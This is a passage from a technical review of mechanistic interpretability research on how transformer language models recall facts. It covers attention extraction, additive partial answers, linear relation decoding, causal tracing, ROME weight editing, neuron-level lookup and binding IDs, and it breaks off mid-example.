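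For each extraction event, Geva and colleagues checked whether any attention head had the answer among its top ten entries for at least one of the subject's tokens. One did in 30.2% of events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. A query can produce several events, because more than one attention layer can extract the answer. GPT-2 XL averaged 2.15 extracting layers per query, or about 2,600 events over 1,209 queries, which is roughly three for each query that had any. The 30.2% could therefore come from many queries with one such event each or from fewer queries in which several layers extracted the same fact.

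GPT-2 XL had 150 matching heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries, and each of these holds hundreds of links, such as Korean to Seoul or Saskatchewan to Canadian. Some links are associations with names or parts of names rather than facts about a subject. One of the seven heads links "Sven" to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, "oglu" to Turkish, and "von" to German. Such a head could help the model name the native language of a Swede called Sven even if the model had learned nothing about him.

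In the other 60% to 70% of events, no single head maps the subject's raw tokens to the answer. The heads in those events probably depend on what earlier layers added to the subject's vector. The MLPs may have written the attribute itself, which the head then extracts, or something more general that the head's weights link to the attribute. The table cannot distinguish these cases because it uses the embeddings of single tokens, whereas a head in layer 36 receives a vector that 35 layers have changed.

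### Recall as a sum of partial answers

Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, yet many had no extraction event in either the attention or the MLP layers. They report that an MLP extracted the answer without any attention layer doing so in 10.2% of cases. About 22% of queries in GPT-2 XL had no event if that is a share of all queries, or about 29% if it is a share of the queries with an MLP event. In the queries with no event, no single layer's output ranked the answer first, so the model may have built it from several contributions that were each too weak or too unspecific to rank it first alone.

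Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, argue that factual recall generally works this way. They studied mainly Pythia-2.8B, which is below the mid-sized range, on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They multiplied each component's output by the output matrix to get its direct contribution to the score, or logit, of every token. Because a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, they could also split its contribution into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They found four kinds of contribution:

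- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their contribution to the answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. They promote attributes of the subject, including some that the prompt did not ask for. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still promotes "basketball".
- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers to the question, such as a range of capital cities, and favour roughly the same ones whatever the subject is.
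- Mixed heads attend to both and add the two kinds of contribution together.
- MLPs at the last position promote many answers of the right type, much as relation heads do.

With invented logits for the Colosseum prompt, the sum might look like this:

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation head | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
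| Total | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

The subject head scores Rome highest, and the other two components score Spain highest. Italy still has the highest total because it is the only candidate that is both a country and connected with the Colosseum. If these were the only three tokens, the totals would give probabilities of about 74% for Italy, 20% for Spain and 6% for Rome.

The wrong answers this mechanism should leave behind appear in the model's output. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", France ranked first, but Belgium and Paris were also among the top three tokens. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models can still answer correctly despite these leftovers because converting logits to probabilities exaggerates the differences between them, so a moderate lead is enough. They also suggest that adding up several simple mechanisms is easier for a model than a longer chain of steps.

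This account is largely compatible with extraction events. Geva and colleagues tested the output of whole attention layers, each of which sums many heads. If the subject head and the relation head in the table were in the same layer, that layer's output would give Italy 4.0 and the other two 2.5 each, which would count as an extraction event. If they were in different layers, neither layer's output would count as one. An extraction event can therefore be a sum of partial answers, and a query without an event may use the same mechanism.

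The additive account has less support on how much each part matters. A transformer's output is always a sum of component outputs, so the substantive claim is that the contributions differ in kind and that none is sufficient alone. Chughtai and colleagues show that all four kinds exist, and that the same three types of head appear in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but they did not measure the relative importance of the four kinds. They describe the tenfold cutoff as somewhat arbitrary. They also found preliminary signs that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

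The method also measures only direct effects on the output, so it cannot show whether the relation, after reaching the last position, changes which heads read the subject and how strongly. Geva and colleagues' description, in which the last position uses the relation to query the subject, depends on such an indirect effect. Chughtai and colleagues also allow for it, noting that the attention of subject heads sometimes depends on the relation.

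### When one matrix can stand in for a relation

The computation between the subject's vector and the answer passes through many heads and MLPs, but its overall effect is sometimes simple. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treated it as a single function F. Its input s is the vector at the last subject position in some middle layer, and its output is the vector from which the model decodes the answer. For a fixed relation, such as "plays the instrument", they tested whether F is close to a linear function:

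F(s) ≈ βWs + b

They got W from the model itself instead of training it. For one example subject s₀, they computed the Jacobian of F, a matrix that records how much each entry of the output would change with a small change in each entry of the input. With W as that matrix, the standard first-order approximation is

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + [F(s₀) − Ws₀]

The part in square brackets does not depend on s, so it serves as b. W and b are averaged over eight example subjects. The factor β, set to 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for the rescaling steps inside the transformer, which make W underestimate how far the output moves.

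They then applied the formula to new subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's own. They call this share faithfulness, but "agreement" is less confusing because the test doesn't ablate anything outside a circuit. Average agreement across the relations was 59% with β at 2.25 and 43% with β at 1. Agreement was still 17% with β at 0, where the formula ignores the subject and gives the same answer every time.

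Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations on GPT-J, and for 48% of the relations the formula reproduced the answer for most subjects. Agreement was about 93% for the superlative form of an adjective, 84% to 87% for a country's capital and about 80% for an athlete's sport, but only 41% to 46% for a person's occupation. For the chief executive of a company, no linear method they tried got above 6%, although GPT-J gave the correct answer for 69 companies. The relations with the lowest agreement were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

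Agreement alone could be a coincidence of the approximation, so they also inverted the formula. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, they computed the change in s that should produce a guitarist's output and added it to his vector. Averaged across relations, these changes produced the intended answer 81% of the time, with the best layer chosen for each relation. The model therefore uses the information that W extracts from s.

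The formula can also recover an answer that the model does not give. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of cases. The formula, applied to GPT-J's vector for the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54%.

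A matrix can fit a relation well even if the model has no separate matrix for that relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied GPT-J's matrix for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Some were more than 70% accurate on the wrong relation. For example, the matrices for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic all picked out gender, and others extracted the country connected with a city or a dish. They conclude that the matrices extract broad properties. This would fit the additive account, in which a subject head can supply a country whether or not the prompt asks for one.

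The subject's vector also seems to determine which relations are linear. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement in OLMo-3-7B was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. The paper then introduces a readout that receives no information about the relation and uses Jacobians from the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" to rank the words that the model is ready to produce about a subject. Across 28 relations, the linear formula tended to work better when this readout ranked the model's answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74. When the model wrote freely about its subjects, it mentioned a city's country 96% of the time and a person's father 11% of the time.

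The exceptions suggest that the number of possible answers also matters. The formula does better than the readout predicts for the gender of a first name, which has only two possible answers. It does worse for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where almost every subject has a different answer.

High agreement can also be misleading because these tests compare only the first token of the answer. In Rohweder and colleagues' data, the model began its answer to "which university did this person attend" with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula that always produced this word would seem accurate. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives a similar warning about relations for which the model and the formula keep producing the same default token.

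### How the relation is spread over heads

Information about which relation a sentence expresses is spread over many attention heads, more widely for some relations than for others. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes on four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to identify the relation from activations at the position just before the model produced the answer. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, a probe that received each head's output separately was right about 90% to 91% of the time. A probe on the combined attention output was right 75% to 87% of the time, so adding the heads' outputs together apparently makes the relation harder to identify.

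When the probe received only what the heads copied from the last token of the subject, accuracy dropped to about 65% even with the heads kept separate, so most of the information about the relation must come from other positions. This agrees with the knockout results, although Popovič and Färber's prompts were quite different from "Beats Music is owned by" because they showed the whole sentence with blanks before the model filled it in.

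In a harder version with 16 relations, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 99% for "constellation" to 40% for "part of". Probes were more precise for relations where a few heads supplied most of the probe's signal, and less precise for relations with many possible answers. Popovič and Färber caution that these findings describe what the probe relies on, which may differ from what the model uses.

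Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, give causal evidence that the relation changes how information moves from the subject to the last position. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Replacing the relation changed how attention to the last subject position was distributed across heads, far more than changing the year did. They selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation, and removed only what these heads carried from the subject to the last position. This changed the top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts that the model had answered correctly. Removing the same kind of contribution from random heads in the same layers, matched for size, changed it in 8% to 12%.

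This supports Geva and colleagues' view that the relation helps select what the last position reads from the subject. The additive account could still hold, since relation heads could promote likely answers at the same time. But this counts against a version of that account in which subject heads always contribute the same attributes and the relation affects only the other components.

### Facts that depend on a date

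The answer can depend on the year as well as on the subject and relation. Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so a model that has learned both facts must use the year to choose between them. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) identified "temporal heads" in Llama-2 and Qwen 1.5 that appeared in almost all the circuits for facts tied to a year and in none of those for unchanging facts. In Llama-2, the clearest cases were one head in layer 15 and one in layer 18.

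Niwa and colleagues traced how the year affects the answer. They kept only questions whose correct answer changed between 2010 and 2020 and for which the model got at least two different answers right. Attention knockout showed that the year enters the computation through the subject's tokens, which attend to it in the early and middle layers, and through the last position, which attends to it directly from the middle layers onward.

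On the route through the subject, the year changes the vector at the last subject position. When Niwa and colleagues copied this vector from a 2010 run into a 2020 run, the logit for the 2010 answer rose, the logit for the 2020 answer fell, and the logits for other years' answers barely changed. A general "2010" component estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change is specific to the person. In these prompts, the selection between facts therefore begins while the model is still enriching the subject's representation, before any information moves from the subject to the last position.

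On the direct route, attention brings the year to the last position, and the MLPs there turn it into a preference for one answer. Niwa and colleagues took the difference between the 2010 and 2020 runs in what the last position reads from the year's tokens, and added it to the 2020 run. This restored 37% to 49% of the gap in logits between the two runs. When they froze the MLP outputs at the last position, the same change restored at most 1%. The attention output on this route doesn't contain an answer that the output matrix can decode, so an extraction test that looks only at attention would miss this route.

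The effects of the two routes roughly add up. Niwa and colleagues let only the subject, only the last position, or both attend to the year, and measured how much each setup raised the correct answer's logit lead over a competitor. The sum of the separate gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes in three of the models and 7% below it in the fourth. Together, the two routes gave 69% to 90% of the gain that the unmodified model got from the year, and the rest came through other tokens.

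Both routes contributed on most questions, but the balance depended on the relation. For political and other offices, the route through the subject accounted for 64% to 75% of the combined gain, compared with 20% to 46% for sports teams. The results come from one English dataset in which the year always precedes the subject. If the year came after the subject, the subject's tokens could not attend to it, and the route through the subject would be unavailable.

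## Whether a fact is stored in one place

The early and middle layers add facts about a subject to the vector at its last token, but it is a separate question which weights those facts come from. One influential answer is that the middle MLP layers hold them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, argued for this in three steps:

1. If noise hides the subject from the model, restoring the outputs of the middle MLP layers at the last subject position brings back the right answer.
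2. Rewriting the weights of one of those layers changes the answer.
3. Those weights therefore store the fact.

Later work has reproduced the first two results. Whether the third step follows from them is much less clear.

### Causal tracing

The method behind the first step, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

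- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved activation back at its own layer and position and lets the later layers compute as usual.

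The effect of that activation is the difference between the last two runs:

effect = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream only at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6 points.

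The 6.6 points come from restoring ten neighbouring MLP layers at once. Restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, which suggests that the outputs of a band of layers add up. For this reason, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact equally well, rather than claiming that each fact has its own layer.

A further experiment tested whether the MLPs recall the fact or merely pass information along. It restored the residual stream at the last subject token but froze the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Vectors restored in low layers lost their effect, while those restored in higher layers kept it. Apparently, the low-layer vectors identify the subject, and the middle MLPs turn that into information that leads to the answer.

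In GPT-J, the effects again clustered at the last subject token. MLPs played a large role there, as did attention at the end of the prompt. Attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2, and Meng and colleagues took this as a hint that attention weights may store more of the facts in GPT-J. Individual facts can differ from the average. The decisive token was "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric.

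### Rewriting a fact in the weights

Tracing only shows that information passes through a point, so Meng and colleagues studied the weights. The last step of an MLP layer multiplies the layer's neuron activations (the expanded vector after the nonlinear function) by a matrix W to produce the output. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats W as a memory of key–value pairs. The key k is a pattern of neuron activations, and the value is the output Wk. One matrix can hold many pairs at once, at least approximately.

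To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. The key k* is the pattern of neuron activations at "Needle" in the chosen layer, averaged over short random texts that end with the name. The value v* comes from a search. The method looks for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's own output at "Needle", and a penalty keeps the continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original. ROME then finds the new matrix Ŵ that returns v* for k* and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

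Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C estimates which neurons tend to be active together, based on 100,000 activation patterns on Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k*. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a key at right angles to k* keeps its old value, and a key with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to k* receives 60% of the change. An edit can therefore also change the output for subjects that the model represents similarly.

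Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset to measure this. Each record asks for a false fact, such as that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow (it is in Ankara). The test then checks whether the model prefers the false answer on the original prompt and on paraphrases, and whether it still gives the true answer for neighbours, such as other organisations based in Ankara. These are the results for GPT-J on 2,000 records, in per cent, with the harmonic mean of the three measures as the overall score:

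| Method | False answer preferred | Also on paraphrases | True answer kept for neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning one MLP layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND (a network trained to make edits) | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

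ROME was the only method whose edits carried over to paraphrases without changing answers about neighbouring subjects. The edits also affected text that mentioned the fact only indirectly. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-J wrote that the island's surroundings include the castle of Edinburgh. But each edit works in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. ROME therefore writes a one-way association from a subject to an answer, which is less than people mean by a fact.

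The edits are weaker evidence about where a fact is stored than they seem. The search for v* can return any vector that makes the model output "Paris". Even if the chosen layer contributed nothing to the original answer, "Seattle", a strong enough vector there could outweigh the other layers' contributions. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can hold an association that the rest of the model will use, but not whether it held the original one.

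Meng and colleagues' better argument was that tracing and editing agree. In GPT-2 XL, edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where tracing found the largest MLP effects. Both results are averages over many facts, so their agreement doesn't show that tracing a given fact reveals where that fact is stored.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

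Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal tracing with ROME fact by fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, restoring five MLP layers at a time and taking the largest effect at any token. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, but tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

They then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

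rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer, so raising it from 0.20 to 0.80 gives a rewrite score of 0.75. If tracing located the fact, editing at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

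The regression is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably comes from the poor results at layer 28. However, the conclusion does not depend on ROME. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing the true answer or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

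Tracing helped most on the task that most resembled it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The mismatch between tracing and editing results also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by zeroing activations.

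Hase and colleagues hypothesise that edits can succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to what earlier layers have written, so a strong edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. This fits the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it means that a successful edit in a layer is not evidence that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues add that tracing is still informative about where activations carry a fact, which is a different question from where to intervene.

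### Looking for the fact in individual neurons

A narrower version of the localised view holds that a fact is stored in a few neurons. Meng and colleagues tested an earlier editing method based on this view, which selects about ten neurons or fewer for each fact and changes what they write to the residual stream. The method had little effect. GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 28.7% of cases after the edit, compared with 22.2% before.

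*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, is the most thorough attempt to read such a lookup out of the neurons. It covers one narrow task, in which the smaller Pythia-2.8B names the sport of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. It includes only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

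One attention head in layer 16 did most of the reading from the final token of the athlete's name, so they first replaced the rest of the model from that point on with a linear classifier built from the head's own weights. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. They then removed the words before the name and all attention from layer 2 upwards. Accuracy was as high as 94% when they kept enough MLP layers, and 85% when they kept only MLP layers 2 to 6. For two-token names, the input to those five MLPs was close to the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname.

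Such a sum cannot identify the sport by itself. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, and a linear score for basketball has the same total for their names as for the invented names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the score is high for both real players, it must also be high for at least one invented name. The five MLPs therefore have to respond to the combination of first and last name, and Nanda and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how they do it.

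On the first hypothesis, single neurons each recognise a combination and write out everything the model knows about that person. Three results count against it:

- Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, especially for connections from layer 2, so the layers build on one another's results.
- The neurons that mattered for one fact about Michael Jordan were mostly not the ones that mattered for another. Across nine facts, only the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympic Games showed a moderate overlap.
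- The neurons that influenced the answer most directly did little of the combining themselves.

For the third result, they measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its two parts would predict:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(Michael Smith) − a(Keith Jordan) + a(Keith Smith)

A neuron's excess response to a full name is its response to both names together, minus its response to each name alone, plus its response to neither. A neuron that adds up evidence for "Michael" and for "Jordan" has an excess of 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while one that fires only for the pair has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the median neuron, the nonlinear step produced only about 23% of the excess, and the rest was present in the neuron's input.

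The second hypothesis is that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a distinctive code that carries no information about sport, and later MLPs look that code up. The early MLPs do break up much of the additive structure. But a probe on those layers could already predict the sport of new athletes better than chance, and the MLPs produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not explain. A mixed version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, fits the data, but Google DeepMind's researchers found it extremely hard to falsify.

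One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. This "baseball neuron" separated baseball players from other athletes with a score of 89%, where guessing gives 50%, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It worked partly by amplifying information that earlier layers had already produced, and it also fired on unrelated text, including the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links".

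Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version" of their goal. They had located the lookup in five layers and could reproduce most of it with a much simpler model, but could not explain how its weights turn a name into a sport. They suggest that there may be little to find, because a name gives only weak clues about a person's sport. The model has no rule to learn, so training can produce any arrangement of weights that gives the right outputs. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying how later layers use its contents. This seems a sensible working policy, though the evidence comes from one kind of fact in one model.

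Neuron-level work has since become more attractive because tracing circuits through neurons is now practical. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. This does not by itself solve the problem in *Fact Finding*, which was to explain what the relevant neurons compute together.

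### Several routes to the same answer

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process a subject before the model can answer, and their study from June 2026 gives the most direct evidence on how many layers one fact involves. Their example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should continue with "German". For comparison they run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which leads to "English". The search works as follows:

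1. Find the earliest layer at which Merkel's vector is good enough, using the freezing test described earlier. In the example this is layer 9.
2. Start from the embedding of the name and try to skip as many layers as possible. The skipped layers receive the activations for Bill Gates. Feeding Merkel's embedding straight into layer 5 gives "English", so the jump is too long. Feeding it into layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
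3. Take the output of layer 4 and repeat. The longest jump that works now leads to layer 8.
4. Stop when the answer survives with no further processing of the name.

The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.97 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, so the paper's description of recall as non-contiguous applies mainly to Qwen.

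When the search continued past the layer found in step 1, up to the top of the model, it found a different path that also produced the answer for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, with 9.47 steps in Llama and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the early steps of one path could be joined to the late steps of the other.

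The state at the end of the path does not always contain everything the model needs. It is necessary, since overwriting it with the other subject's state broke the answer in more than 99% of cases, but it was often not enough when the lower layers had the other subject's activations, as the earlier failure rates of 44.5% and 56.05% show. Leftover signals from Bill Gates might explain some of these failures but not all, because giving the finished state to every layer, which leaves no trace of Gates, still failed on 37.0% and 62.65%. In about half of Llama's paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one earlier layer had to pass information about the subject directly to later tokens.

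These results make it hard to maintain that one layer retrieves a given fact, but they are weaker evidence about storage than Hochman and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the knowledge itself is distributed. By their definition, a layer on the path may extract part of the answer, prepare the subject's vector for extraction, or convert what another layer extracted into a usable form. Only the first involves stored facts. A path of six steps could consist of one layer that holds the fact and five that do other necessary work, and the method cannot distinguish that case from distributed storage.

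The search is also greedy, taking the longest jump available at each step and never reconsidering. It therefore probably misses many paths, and the 80% figures are best read as a lower bound on redundancy. It is unclear whether the models use the alternative paths in normal runs, and the researchers raise the possibility that these paths are unused remnants of training. The depth of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received Merkel's own earlier vector instead of activations for Bill Gates, the path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended around layer 18 in Llama and layer 21 in Qwen.

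Hochman and colleagues propose that their result explains the mismatch between tracing and editing. If recall requires several steps, an edit at any of them can change the answer, wherever the fact came from. This explanation is plausible and compatible with the overriding that Hase and colleagues describe, but no experiment has yet compared a fact's path with the layers where editing it works.

### What theory allows

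Recent theoretical work studies how a transformer could store facts, usually in single-layer models with invented facts. Much of it develops the key–value picture and finds that this kind of storage can be very efficient. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes MLPs that hold close to the theoretical maximum number of facts per parameter. It shows that a transformer can use them for recall with more than 99% accuracy, but only after architectural changes such as removing the residual connections. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives an explicit formula for the weights, under which W parameters hold a number of facts proportional to W / log W. It also argues that schemes that assign individual neurons to individual facts scale worse.

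In a Hebbian memory, each fact adds a small term to the same weights, so a fact can be stored entirely in one layer without having its own neuron. That would explain why researchers have failed to find facts in single neurons, though nobody has shown that GPT-J or any other pretrained model uses this scheme. Training can reach similar efficiency in simple cases. According to *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026), a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can in some settings reach the optimal capacity, where the number of items it recalls grows in proportion to the size of the MLP.

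Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe a different arrangement, in which each subject's vector combines its attributes and the MLP stores no facts. The vector for Angela Merkel might contain components for "German", "Hamburg" and "chemist". The relation determines which component the MLP lets through. The paper proves that, for N subjects and R relations, vectors whose dimension is proportional to R log N are enough. The total parameter count is about the same as in the key–value picture, but most of the parameters are in the table of subject vectors.

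One study trained a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see how it would store them. When the subject vectors were trainable, 128 entries per vector were enough to memorise all the facts for up to 16 relations. When the vectors were frozen at random values, 16 relations required at least 512 entries. The researchers then froze a trained model, invented a new set of facts, and computed subject vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts without any training on them, so it must have learned a general way of selecting attributes.

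It is less clear what this means for a pretrained model. Most names span several tokens, so the embedding table has no single entry for Angela Merkel, for example. Earlier layers would have to combine the tokens into one vector, and their weights would have to supply the attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues used linear probes to read many attributes from the last subject token in five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For people, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer (1 if it always ranks first) was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. This supports the idea that later layers select from a prepared vector, but the evidence is correlational and doesn't show where the attributes come from.

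### Which conclusions survive

The experiments support a modest version of the localised view. Recall in GPT-J depends heavily on the early and middle MLPs at the last subject token, which agrees with the knockout results of Geva and colleagues. ROME also shows that editing the weights of a single MLP layer can store an association that generalises to new wordings.

The evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that a fact is stored where tracing finds its largest effect. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally has a negligible effect, editing works about as well elsewhere, and attention heads store some associations in their own weights. The neuron-level results also give no reason to expect a fact to have its own neurons.

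Researchers have not settled whether a model stores several copies of a fact or one copy that takes several layers to use. Either would produce long paths, successful edits in many layers, and a weak link between where tracing locates a fact and where editing it works. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove a fact from one layer's weights, without inserting a new answer that masks it, and check whether the other layers can still supply it.

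## Binding IDs: how a model marks which attribute belongs to which entity

In Feng and Steinhardt's prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. To work out which city Bob lives in, a model has to represent which country goes with which person, because a prompt in which Alice and Bob swapped homes would contain the same people and countries. Representing these pairings is known as the binding problem.

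Feng and Steinhardt propose that models usually link a person to a country by giving the pair an abstract tag, the binding ID, and attaching it to both. This method is less direct than storing the pair together, for example by writing "Alice" into the vector at "France". The tag has nothing to do with the particular person or country it marks.

### Two predictions

The hypothesis has four parts:

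1. The model assigns each pair its own ID, which does not depend on what the pair contains.
2. The activations at a person's name hold the name and the pair's ID.
3. The activations at a country hold the country and the same ID.
4. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose ID matches Bob's.

It also includes the stronger claim that nothing else in these activations affects the answer. This leads to two predictions, which Feng and Steinhardt tested on LLaMA-30b, a model well above the mid-sized range. They changed the activations at a name or a country in all layers at once. For names, they also changed the activations at the next token, because it carried binding information too.

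The first prediction, factorizability, is that the activations at one country can replace those at another if both carry the same ID. Suppose a second prompt begins by saying that Carol lives in the capital city of Italy. "France" and "Italy" each belong to the first pair in their prompt, so both should carry ID 0. If the researcher copies the activations at "Italy" over those at "France", the model should answer that Alice lives in Rome and Bob still lives in Bangkok. If the model had stored each person's name with the country instead of an ID, the copied activations would still refer to Carol, and a question about Alice would have no matching country.

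LLaMA-30b behaved as the hypothesis predicts. After the replacement, it favoured the new answer for the first person and kept the old answer for the second. When the researchers copied the name as well, the model answered correctly about the new person. Its predictions about the original person were then close to uniform, as expected if her name is no longer in the activations.

The second prediction is position independence. If the model matches by ID, exchanging the positions of the two countries should not change its answers. This is easy to test in LLaMA and Pythia models because they encode position by rotating the queries and keys inside each attention layer, so a researcher can change the position that attention assigns to a vector without changing the vector itself. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other one token at a time until they had exchanged places, then did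 the same with the countries. If position encoded the binding, the answers should have switched completely. Moving the names had almost no effect, and moving the countries had a small one.

A country at a later position received a slightly higher probability, whichever person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding, which seems right, since this way of encoding position tends to weaken attention to distant tokens. To correct for it, they subtract each answer's median log-probability over all the questions from its log-probability on each question. Their reported accuracies include this correction, which doesn't use the correct answers.

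The position test moves the vectors only after the model has built them. It shows that the model does not look up the answer by its location, but the ID itself could still come from the pair's place in the list.

### IDs as vectors

An ID could combine with a name or a country in many ways. Feng and Steinhardt tested the simplest, which is addition:

activation at an entity = entity vector + entity ID vector
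activation at an attribute = attribute vector + attribute ID vector

An example with invented numbers in two dimensions shows what this predicts. Let the first number encode the content and the second the ID. Alice is (3, 0), Bob (5, 0), France (7, 0) and Thailand (9, 0). The first pair's ID vector is (0, 1) and the second pair's is (0, 2). Adding them gives the first row of the table below. The model answers a question about Alice by finding the country with the same second number as hers, which is France, and then recalls that its capital is Paris. The other rows show what happens when a researcher exchanges the ID vectors:

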